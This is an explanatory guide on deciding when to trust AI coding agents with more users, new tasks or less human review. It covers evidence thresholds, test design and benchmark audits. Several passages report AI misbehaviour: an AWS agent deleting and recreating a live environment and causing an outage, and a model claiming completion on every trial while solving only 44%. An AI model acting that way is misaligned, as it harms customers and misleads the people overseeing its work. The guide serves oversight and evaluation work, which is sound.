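# When to promote an AI coding model from trial to trusted use

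## What is promoted, and what promotion changes

A coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read a repository (the store of a project's code and its history), edit files, run commands and propose changes. When a laboratory releases a new model, a team that relies on a coding agent has to decide whether to replace its current model (the incumbent) with the new one (the candidate), and later whether to let the new model work with less supervision. Laboratories face the same decision about their own agents. Promotion is permission for a model to serve more users, take on more kinds of task or act with less supervision.

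### From ticket to merged pull request

The work usually starts with a ticket, a short written request such as "this test fails about one time in ten". Stripe's *Minions* describes how the payments company's in-house agents handle this work. An engineer starts a run from a chat thread or a ticket. Within ten seconds, the agent has its own machine with the company's code on it and no connection to live systems or the internet. The agent works there alone until it has a change to show.

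The work on that machine runs in a loop. The software around the model sends it the ticket, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either text or a request to use a tool, such as reading a file, replacing a line or running a test. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose loop ends when the model returns text without a tool request. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent runs a failing test to confirm the failure, reads the relevant files, applies a patch, and repeats the loop until all the tests pass.

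The harness is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, permissions and control loop. *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Writers still disagree about exactly where the harness begins and ends, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes, and some call part of it the scaffold. An "evaluation harness" is a different program, which feeds test tasks to an agent and records the scores. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reserves the term "agent harness" for software that controls the agent while it runs.

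Stripe then checks the agent's code. An automatic check of the code's form takes under five seconds, and the test servers then select the relevant tests from over three million. If some fail and have no automatic fix, the agent gets the failures back and has one more attempt. An engineer then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that is reviewed before anyone merges it, and a second engineer reviews it. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a similar process in a product on general sale. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that in this product the draft pull request is opened first and the agent fills it in as it works. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* reports that Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code, all of them reviewed by humans.

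A grader is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, such as a test, a reviewer or another model. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader accepts. An agent's own report that it has finished is no substitute for the grader's decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a long technical review, describes 1,750 runs of four models. One model submitted work in every one of its trials, but an independent check found that it had solved 44% of them.

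### The unit of promotion

A trial tests a model inside a particular harness, not the model alone. Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept one model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of an open-source harness, Qwen Code, on 50 bug-fixing tasks. They found no statistically significant improvement in the share of tasks solved, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) and tool calls. Some early releases did better than later ones, and the project's own automatic checks caught none of the drops in quality that the researchers documented. With only 50 tasks, the study could have missed a modest gain. When users complain that "the model got worse", the cause may be a harness update.

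If the harness changes between the test and the rollout, the team is running something it did not test. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) considers a promotion justified only if the evidence comes from the same model version, instructions, tool definitions and settings that go into use. Few teams could prove this from their records. None of the 47 software-delivery and model-serving platforms Azarang surveyed stored by default a fingerprint of that whole combination, meaning an identifier that changes whenever the contents change. Sixteen of the 27 model-serving and agent platforms assigned version numbers, but someone can later point those labels at something else. Where a team pins the model version and keeps its prompts and tools fixed in the repository, Azarang expects ordinary version records to be enough.

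The model named in a request may not be the one that answers it. René Zander, who runs ten scheduled agents for his own business and for clients, points out that a request to Anthropic's Fable 5 may sometimes go to Opus 4.8. His advice in *The Next Model Shipped Before My Last One Finished Probation* includes recording which model answered.

### Three kinds of promotion

**More users.** Suppose an agent has worked well for a firm's Android developers, and the iOS developers now want it. In *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026), Android projects accepted every interface translation that agents proposed but accepted new features and restructured code much less often. The iOS projects accepted different kinds of change at similar rates. What the Android team had learned about when to trust its agent would therefore be of little use to the iOS team. New users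 also bring new reviewers, and Jarmak observes that a record built on one person's reviews measures that person as much as the agent. The evidence for this kind of promotion has to come from the new users' own repositories and reviewers.

Promotion can give an agent new kinds of task, such as building features when it has so far only corrected documentation. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that projects accepted 82.1% of agents' documentation changes and 66.1% of their features. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found a higher acceptance rate for documentation. The exact rates are less reliable, since acceptance for GitHub's Copilot was 68% in the first study and 45% in the second. Agents may be worse at features, or reviewers may just be more lenient about documentation. In either case, a good record on documentation cannot replace tests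 on features.

**Less supervision.** An agent's existing record is most misleading when promotion reduces supervision. Jarmak imagines a reviewer who approves every database query an agent proposes, but only after correcting its time window or the customer it applies to. The approval rate is 100%, yet without the reviewer every one of those errors would go through. A better measure is the share of proposals that the reviewer accepted unchanged, though that share also rises when a reviewer stops reading carefully. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own correction-rate test. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) states the general rule that evidence of analytical competence is not evidence for autonomous execution.

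The team needs evidence of what the agent does when nobody steps in, especially how often it commits a serious failure. A serious failure is an action or defect whose harm is large or hard to reverse, such as lost data or work outside the permissions given. At Zup, developers began in a mode where they confirmed each edit and command, and many later moved to one where they did not. Pinto and colleagues credit this gradual move with winning developers over, but a developer's growing comfort is weak evidence about the agent.

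### Qualification, probation and wider use

A careful team decides in stages. The candidate must pass qualification tests before it does real work. It then enters probation, a period of limited, monitored real work, after which the team promotes it to wider use, holds it where it is or withdraws it. The team needs probation because the live environment differs from the test environment in ways nobody has listed, so a clean test result is only partial evidence of how the candidate will do in live use. A later request for more freedom starts the sequence again, with tests that fit the request.

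"Qualification" is borrowed from engineering, where parts are qualified before they are built into a machine, and "probation" from employment. Machine learning has no settled definition of either term. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) uses "benchmark qualification" for passing fixed tests and strictly distinguishes it from "serving promotion", which also requires independent review and a controlled rollout. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has shadow, trial and production modes, while agents in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) go from draft to approved to published. The meaning of "promotion" varies too. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models, it is the point at which a saved version from a training run becomes the team's model.

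Zander's procedure shows the steps on a small scale, for a scheduled agent that writes a morning briefing. The old and new models both run 15 stored cases, of which eight are routine, four are awkward and three have a broken tool or missing data. The new model must commit no unsafe action, break none of the fixed rules and pass at least as many cases as the old one. For its first three real runs it may only write drafts, with the old model running alongside, and the old model returns if the new one breaks any rule. Zander calls all of this probation, although the 15 cases are qualification in the sense above. Three runs is also very few, because a fault that occurs in one run in ten would be absent from all three 73% of the time.

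### Two errors and who pays for them

False promotion means promoting a model that does not meet the stated criteria. The opposite error is holding back a model that meets them and would have worked better than the incumbent.

When people still review every change, a false promotion affects reviewers first, because they have more bad proposals to catch. The ones they miss affect the engineers on call and then customers. Developers do not always check AI-written code. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI-written code to be correct, and 48% always checked it before committing it.

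Without review the harm is more direct. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's own agent, Kiro, change a live system with no human intervention. *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* (Jacobs) cites insiders who said that the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, and that a service that shows customers their costs was interrupted for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Amazon blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and said that no customer had enquired about the interruption. The two accounts are compatible, since someone gave the agent more access than it should have had and the agent used it. Neither account mentions a new model, so the case illustrates the harm of giving an agent too much freedom but is not evidence of a faulty test.

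Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that, after further outages, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for every AI-assisted change. These approvals took up senior engineers' time.

Holding back a better model does less visible harm, since nobody files an incident report about a bug the model would have fixed. Developers keep repairing weaker proposals, and reviewers keep reading changes that did not need review. Customers are also worse off if the better model would have caused fewer serious failures, and the laboratory that built it loses business. Slow testing does the same harm as a wrong refusal for as long as the testing lasts. Zander notes that Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026 and Fable 5 twelve days later. A month-long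 trial of Opus 4.8 would therefore have ended with Fable 5 already on sale.

With the same evidence, a stricter bar means that fewer unfit models are promoted but more fit ones are refused. More or better evidence can reduce both errors.

### One firm, two requests

In this invented example, a firm's engineers use a coding agent every day and review every pull request it opens. A laboratory has released a candidate that might replace this incumbent, and the firm can test it on 200 private tasks from its own repositories. The engineering team first asks to replace the incumbent with the candidate while people keep reviewing every change. Its second request, if that goes well, is to let the candidate merge low-risk changes, such as documentation corrections, without review. The first request is a promotion to more users, because the candidate goes from serving nobody to serving everyone the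 incumbent serves. The second is a promotion to less supervision.

Suppose the candidate passes 140 of the 200 tasks, a measured pass rate of 70%. Its true pass rate is the share it would pass over all the firm's work of this kind, across repeated attempts, which nobody can observe. The measured rate differs from the true rate by luck, because another 200 tasks might have been slightly easier or harder, and the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Jarmak cites 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, in which the pass rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for such luck. For 140 passes out of 200, it runs from about 63% to 76% by Wilson's standard formula. If the firm drew 200 fresh tasks many times and computed a range each time, about 95 in every 100 ranges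 would contain the true pass rate. More tasks give a narrower range. For example, a 90% pass rate gives a range of about 60% to 98% with 10 tasks, and about 83% to 94% with 100.

The interval accounts only for luck. If the 200 tasks are easier than the firm's daily work, or the grader accepts broken changes, a thousand more tasks of the same sort would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. A pass rate also counts every failure equally, whether the agent left a spelling mistake or deleted a customer table. The 140 passes are therefore useful evidence for the first request but very little evidence for the second.

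## Stating the criteria before testing

Almost any test result would fit the claim that "the new model is better, and safe enough to use", so a team that starts with that claim can find a reason to promote the model once the results are in. Suppose the new model and the current one are equally good, and the team compares them on five unrelated measures, each equally likely to favour either model. The new model will come out ahead on at least one measure 97% of the time. The team can avoid picking a favourable measure afterwards by writing down the measure and the threshold before it runs the tests.

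### A claim that can fail

A promotion claim states, before testing, what the candidate must do to earn a particular permission. The table gives a claim for each of the example firm's two requests, using invented figures.

| Part of the claim | Replacing the incumbent | Merging without review |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | Candidate version 2.1 in harness release 48, with the prompts and tools stored in that release | The same |
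| Task classes | Bug fixes, tests and small features in the firm's own repositories | Corrections to existing documentation, with no other file changed |
| Permissions | Edit a copy of the repository, run tests and open pull requests, with no access to live systems | Also merge those corrections and notify the owning team, which has a day to undo them |
| Measure | Pass rate, compared with the incumbent's on the same tasks | Share of merged changes that contain a serious defect |
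| Threshold | No more than 5 percentage points below the incumbent | Below 1 in 2,500 |
| Confidence required | 95% | 95% |
| Automatic refusal | Any serious failure during the tests | Any serious failure during the tests |

The claim names a fixed model version and harness because, as Jarmak notes, changing either reopens the question.

Task classes need narrow boundaries. An operations agent may have restarted services hundreds of times without trouble, but Jarmak points out that this is no evidence that it can safely replace the passwords and keys those services use. A bad restart can usually be fixed by restarting again, but a bad key change can lock operators out. Changes of the same type can also differ greatly in risk. PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes how the company, which makes incident-response software, labels every change in two ways. The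 first label is one of ten types of work, such as documentation, new features or database changes. The second is one of five impact tiers, based on how far the change reaches and how hard it would be to undo, so there are fifty possible groups.

Permissions need the same precision, because "without review" is ambiguous. Bala Priya C's *When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval* (2026) sets out a scale from 0 to 5 for agents that run software systems. At level 4 the agent acts and then notifies people, who can override it within a set time. At level 5 it notifies nobody, and people find out from the logs. The example firm is requesting level 4.

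The measure depends on a definition of a correct outcome. In Jarmak's examples, a restart command that reports success does not count as correct if the service never recovers, nor does a merged patch that the team has to revert because it fails in live use. The record must also include proposals that reviewers rejected or let expire, because counting only the changes that went ahead omits many of the agent's failures.

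Under the confidence requirement, the agent's permissions stay as they were if the results are compatible with both meeting and missing the threshold, because the team has not established that the agent meets it.

### Trade-offs and fixed limits

A team can reasonably trade pass rate, cost and speed against one another. A candidate that passes 68% of tasks at half the price may suit a firm better than an incumbent that passes 70%. The 5 points in the table are the firm's non-inferiority margin, the largest loss against the incumbent that it agreed in advance to accept.

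Serious failures need a limit separate from the pass rate. Suppose the incumbent passes 132 of the firm's 200 tasks and the candidate passes 140, but the candidate deletes a customer table in one of its failures. The candidate still has the higher pass rate, and even if the firm weighted the deletion more heavily, enough extra bug fixes could make up for it. With a separate limit, the firm rejects the candidate however many bugs it fixes.

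The firm derives such a limit from costs, as the next part describes. It weighs those costs once, before testing, when nobody yet has a favourite model. The limit then stays fixed, even if a model has a higher pass rate or a lower price.

Some actions may not belong in a promotion claim. Bala Priya C would always require human approval for changes to a live database, anything that could lose data, changes to security settings, actions that affect more than a set share of live capacity, and anything done during a declared major incident. She would require it whatever the agent's record, because a wrong action would be so harmful. Jarmak also keeps permanent approval for irreversible and far-reaching actions, partly because when failures are rare and very harmful, a team may never collect enough observations to show that they are rare enough, even if every outcome so far has been good.

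A permanent rule can be challenged because human approvers also make mistakes and a future agent might make fewer. Jarmak's statistical reason is the stronger of the two, because it explains why a clean record at one firm would not settle that dispute.

### A threshold from costs

The firm can calculate a limit on the rate of serious defects in changes it is willing to merge without review. Let B be what the firm saves by not reviewing a change, C the cost of a serious defect that a review would have stopped, and p the probability that a change contains such a defect. Merging without review then saves the firm B − pC per change on average, which is positive only while p is below B/C.

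Suppose, again with invented figures, that a review takes 12 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so B is $20, and that a serious defect costs $50,000. The limit is then 20/50,000, or 1 in 2,500.

Over 10,000 merges the firm saves $200,000 of review time, and four serious defects would cancel that saving. A rate of 1 in 2,500 is therefore the worst the firm could accept, not a target. At 1 in 1,000 it would lose $300,000, and at 1 in 10,000 it would gain $150,000. It is also hard to show that a model meets the 1 in 2,500 limit, since 95% confidence would take about 7,500 independent changes in a row without a serious defect.

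B should include only the saving from skipping review. PagerDuty estimated from the timing of saved changes that more than half of its pull requests took less than an hour of active work to write. Such an estimate helps a team choose which work to give to an agent, but the team saves that writing time even if people still review everything.

The formula leaves out minor defects. If those a reviewer would have caught cost the firm an average of $4 per change, the real saving is $16 and the limit tightens to 1 in 3,125. The limit also depends on how good the reviews are. When reviewers miss half of all serious defects, removing them lets through only the half they would have caught, so the break-even rate among all proposed changes, leaving minor defects aside, rises to 1 in 1,250. That is a poor reason to relax the limit, because the firm is already paying for the defects its reviewers miss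 and might do better to improve the reviews than to abolish them.

A single figure for C can also hide harm the firm could not recover from. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 serious defects cost $10,000 each and the remaining one costs $40 million. The average is still about $50,000, so the formula gives the same limit even if the firm could not survive a $40 million loss. Some harm, such as losing the only copy of a customer's records, has no sensible price. Other harm falls on customers and does not appear in the firm's accounts unless the firm deliberately includes it.

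Defects may also arrive together. One model writes all the changes, so a single mistaken assumption can put the same wrong command into forty guides in an afternoon. Forty defects in 100,000 changes is a rate of exactly 1 in 2,500, but forty at once may be far harder to handle than forty separate ones, because the same few engineers have to repair them all. Correlation also weakens the evidence, because thousands of clean changes that never touched the mistaken assumption are weak evidence of what happens when one does.

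### When somebody checks the output

The limit of 1 in 2,500 is so strict because nobody reviews the changes before they merge. When engineers review every pull request, a serious defect must also get past them. If they catch nine in ten, a rate of 1 in 250 among the agent's proposals becomes 1 in 2,500 among merged changes. The same agent can therefore be acceptable for one of the firm's requests but not the other.

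Aviation has long made this distinction for software tools. DO-178C is a standard for developing aircraft software, and DO-330 is its companion for qualifying the tools that help to write and check that software. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts them as one way, though not the only way, to show that aircraft software meets the rules, in its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a manufacturer must qualify a tool if it intends to rely on the tool's output without fully checking it by hand. *DO-330 Introduction*, by the training firm AFuzion, reduces the decision to whether anyone otherwise verifies the output.

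How strict the qualification must be depends on what a faulty tool could do. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from a maker of testing tools, gives the three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the manufacturer also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other check or development step.
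- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the manufacturer relies on it only for the check it performs. One example is a program that compares code with a coding standard.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). Software level A is for functions whose failure would be most severe, and TQL-1 is the most demanding tool level.

| Tool meets | Software level A | Software level B | Software level C | Software level D |
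|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, a user can qualify a tool at TQL-5 without any data from its maker, by stating what the tool must do and showing that it does so in the user's own environment. TQL-4 also requires describing all the tool's functions and verifying that the tool matches the description. Pothon also says that qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing the aircraft software.

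Under this scheme, a coding agent would usually need no DO-330 qualification if an engineer fully checks every change it makes. An agent that merges its own changes would meet Criterion 1. A model that reviews code would meet Criterion 3, or Criterion 2 if the team used its verdicts to justify dropping a different check.

Approval under DO-330, like a promotion claim, applies only to a particular version and use. Pothon notes that a manufacturer may reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the version, requirements and environment are unchanged and the new use needs the same qualification level or a lower one. If the tool or its environment changes, the FAA circular calls for an analysis of what the change affects.

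DO-330 allows a process that closely resembles promotion to less supervision. A manufacturer first qualifies a checking tool at TQL-5 and keeps its other checks in place. If the service record then shows that some of those checks never find an error, the manufacturer may propose to drop them and qualify the tool at TQL-4, using that record as part of the evidence. For a coding agent, the equivalent record would be a long run of careful reviews that found nothing to correct.

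The analogy fails at the highest levels. To qualify a code generator, according to Pothon, its makers write down every rule by which it turns input into code, verify the rules, and then test that the program follows them. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, because it learned its behaviour from examples, its input is often a loosely worded ticket, and it can answer the same ticket differently on two attempts. Testers of an ordinary generator can use one input file to represent a class of equivalent files, but a language model that succeeds on one ticket may fail on a similar one, or on the same one tomorrow. The team has to estimate the model's failure rate instead, so its claim needs a confidence level.

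DO-330 also suggests the option of leaving the agent unqualified and qualifying the tools that check its work. According to Pothon, a qualified tool may verify an unqualified one only if the checks cover everything that matters about the output, the unqualified tool cannot interfere with the checker, and no single error can affect both. For the firm's documentation changes, a simple program could confirm that no other file has changed, but not that the corrected text is true. A second copy of the same model could check the text, but it might miss an error for the same reason the first copy made it.

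### Criteria proposed for coding agents

Several writers have proposed criteria specifically for agents. For example, *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) defines five levels of autonomy for coding agents and the evidence an agent must provide before a team grants each level.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | Apply every change | None |
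| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | Approve the work | An accurate record of which edits took effect; a report of how often the agent hands back unchecked work |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval at each step | Review only unverified or disputed claims | A check or a warning flag for every claim of completion; a rate of unchecked work within target; no leaked credentials |
| L3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on one another | Audit samples | A record of the exact file versions passed between agents; enough verified claims on a set of reference tasks; alerts for disputed claims |
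| L4 | Merge and deploy within a policy | Set the policy and review audits | A signed record of each change's origin; completed tasks confirmed by an independent test; a log that can be replayed; automatic withdrawal if results worsen |

Khan and K S measured baselines for some of these criteria in 45 sessions from one developer using one agent product. The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing. For 136 of them (42%), a check had run between the edit and the item being marked complete. Khan and K S propose a target of at least 95% for this rate at L3.

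The levels are a proposal, and neither the part of the system that would enforce them nor the set of reference tasks has been built yet. The prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as proof. The targets also include no maximum rate of serious defects, which a team would need before letting an agent merge and deploy at L4.

PagerDuty tracks its agent's changeless approval rate, the share of pull requests that human reviewers approve without asking for revisions. A group of changes becomes eligible for automatic approval once the company has seen enough examples from it and the rate stays above that group's threshold. Any work that no policy covers still goes to a person. PagerDuty does not publish the thresholds or the number of examples it requires.

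PagerDuty is collecting evidence but has not yet put the rule into force, so its system makes no merge decisions. The company acknowledges that careless reviewing can raise the approval rate. Early users may also be unusually forgiving, so the first results could look better than later ones. If agents' pull requests get more approvals, PagerDuty does not yet know whether the reason is fewer errors or easier review.

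In one article, Bala Priya C considers an agent ready for more autonomy on a type of action when people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes. Jarmak traces the figure to this article and finds that it is a rule of thumb with no measurement behind it. Jarmak recommends that each team decide what difference in performance would change its decision, then collect enough observations to detect that difference. This procedure also has little direct support, since by Jarmak's own account it rests on the same article and one controlled study of how well people understand what agents do.

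The 95% figure also measures something different from the B/C limit. It allows reviewers to change or reject 1 proposal in 20, and most of their objections may be trivial. Even if every proposal approved unchanged had no serious defects, no more than 1 in 125 of the objections could concern one if the model is to stay within the limit of 1 in 2,500. The approval rate alone is not enough to establish whether it does. The 95% target in *Soei* does not support the figure either, because it measures the share of completion claims backed by a check.

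Work on agents that interpret satellite images after disasters is no further along. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar ladder for these agents but leaves the thresholds to the emergency services that would use them. It reports that no agent has formally passed even the first gate. None of the twelve published test suites it examines measures both whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task and whether it declines questions that can't be answered from the images.

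None of these proposals comes with evidence that agents that met its criterion caused fewer serious failures than agents that did not, so the firm has no proven threshold to borrow. It can still defend 1 in 2,500 more easily than 95%, because a colleague who doubts the limit can dispute the $20 or the $50,000 and recalculate it.

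## Choosing test tasks that resemble the work

The example firm's first claim is about bug fixes, tests and small features in its own repositories. When a laboratory releases a new model, it publishes scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The best-known coding benchmarks use open-source code. A high score is a reason to try the model, but it cannot show that the model meets the firm's claim. Recent audits have found that such scores are a poor measure even of open-source work.

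### How SWE-bench builds a task

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a user's report of a bug or request for a feature) and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

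The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch succeeds if the tests that failed now pass and the tests that already passed still do. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

This method produces realistic tasks with little effort, but some of the tests reject correct solutions. A developer writes the tests to confirm one particular fix, while the benchmark uses them to judge every possible fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the benchmark and kept 500, which it published as SWE-bench Verified.

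### What the audits found

Many faults remained after that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

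In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description doesn't give. A correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests cover all of them.

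OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be most common, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Jarmak calculates that it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The unaudited tasks may include more faulty ones. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI eight months earlier, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, judged 14 invalid and extrapolated. OpenAI's count exceeds the top of their range even if every unaudited task is sound.

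OpenAI also found that models had seen test tasks or their answers during training, a problem known as contamination. It used GPT-5 to question three models from different laboratories about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identifier alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which Django release had introduced it.

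Nobody has a reliable figure for how much contamination adds to a score. Jarmak cites a comparison in which models did about three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on control tasks, but the control tasks may have been harder. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no advantage among the ten best systems on older tasks, which models have had more chances to see. They caution that a task's age is only a rough guide to whether a model has seen it. A team therefore can't correct a public score by subtracting a standard amount.

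After the first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also takes its tasks from the history of real projects. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and this review found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

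If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. On others, a model may have guessed the unstated requirement or already known it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of the whole set, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied answers from the projects' commit histories.

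Even if every task were repaired, SWE-bench Verified would still have the wrong mix of work for most firms. Brand and Denain found that 87% of its tasks are bug fixes, about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half come from a single web framework, Django. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built at Meta from requests that developers had typed into the company's coding assistant. Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and new features were the largest groups, but no group exceeded a quarter of the tasks. Most of the code was in Hack, a language that SWE-bench does not contain. A project might also reject a change that passes the tests, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows.

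### A score belongs to a model and its harness

Public rankings also suggest more precision than their data can support. Liu and colleagues analysed 254 submissions to four versions of SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two systems each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 tasks showed any difference between them. Among the top thirty, no two adjacent systems differed by a statistically significant amount. They may still differ in ability, but 500 tasks of this kind are too few to show it.

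The harness made a larger difference than the 8.8-percentage-point gap between first and thirtieth place. The nine harnesses that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 168 to 317 tasks, a spread of 29.8 points. Two harnesses, Agentless and EPAM's, reversed order between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so a team cannot measure a harness's effect once and apply it to every model.

These comparisons were not controlled experiments. The teams behind the submissions chose their own models and put in different amounts of effort, and each submission was a single run, so some of the spread is run-to-run variation. The submissions also date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may depend less on the harness. But a team can't know how much its harness affects a model it has never used.

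The example firm therefore has to qualify the model and the harness together. It should run the candidate in the harness its engineers will use and ignore the score the candidate earned in the laboratory's harness. This can be unfair to the candidate, because the firm has spent months adjusting its prompts and tools to the incumbent. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools in their test harness at all. The firm can adapt the harness to the candidate, provided it does so before the test.

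### Building a private task set

The firm starts from the task classes in its claim, lists recent merged pull requests in those classes and draws tasks from the list at random. Recent work matters because it uses the libraries and conventions that the agent will work with. If the firm has kept engineers' original requests to the agent, it can use them as the task descriptions. Jha and colleagues do this and discard any change that came from more than one conversation, so that each request matches one piece of code.

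Their method probably favors the incumbent when used to choose between models. Every task ended in merged code that Meta's existing assistant had helped to write, so the set leaves out requests that developers abandoned after the assistant failed. Including changes that engineers wrote without the assistant reduces this bias.

Next, the firm restores the code to its state just before the change. In a small repository, this means checking out an earlier version. That doesn't work in Meta's huge shared repository, because compilers expire within 30 to 365 days and the search services cover only recent code. Jha and colleagues instead undo only that change in the current code, and drop the task if later changes prevent this. *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (2026) takes a snapshot of a repository and makes tasks only from pull requests merged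 afterwards. This suits a harness that uses a search index or stored notes, because nothing built from the snapshot can contain a later fix.

The answer can still leak in several ways:

- **The description.** A pull request usually explains its own solution, so somebody has to rewrite it as a goal with any necessary constraints. A model that does the rewriting can leak the answer again. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model writes each description with the finished patch in view, and its developers had to add filters for leaked details.
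- **The repository's history.** An agent that can run commands can look for the later commit that contains the fix.
- **Internal tools.** At Meta, a prompt that mentioned the finished change by number would have let the agent look it up, so Jha and colleagues removed such prompts.

Some hints are a legitimate part of a test task. Brand and Denain point out that people who report bugs often suggest a fix, and an agent will see those suggestions in real use. A sensible rule is to keep whatever was available when the work began and remove anything that exists only because somebody finished it.

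The firm then runs the tests several times to check that they consistently fail on the old code and pass with the merged fix, because some tests fail at random. Jha and colleagues run each test three times on the old code and count only the third result, since the first runs often fail while the test machine is still starting up. These runs don't show whether the tests would reject a different but correct solution, which was the most common fault in SWE-bench Verified. To check this directly, an engineer can write a second correct solution, with different names and structure, and see whether it passes.

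Building test tasks from real work takes time, and teams are looking for ways to automate it. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes an agent that builds a benchmark from a company's merged changes and accepts it only if models known to be stronger score higher than weaker ones. This check catches tasks that are far too easy or too noisy. But it is risky when a company is using the benchmark to choose a model, because it could reject a sound set of tasks on which a supposedly weaker model works better for that company.

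The mix of test tasks should also match the mix of the firm's work. Suppose 60% of the relevant work is fixing bugs, 25% is writing tests and 15% is building small features. A set of 200 tasks should then contain 120 bug fixes, 50 test-writing tasks and 30 small features.

| Task class (invented figures) | Tasks | Candidate passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| Tests | 50 | 34 | 68% |
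| Small features | 30 | 16 | 53% |
| All | 200 | 140 | 70% |

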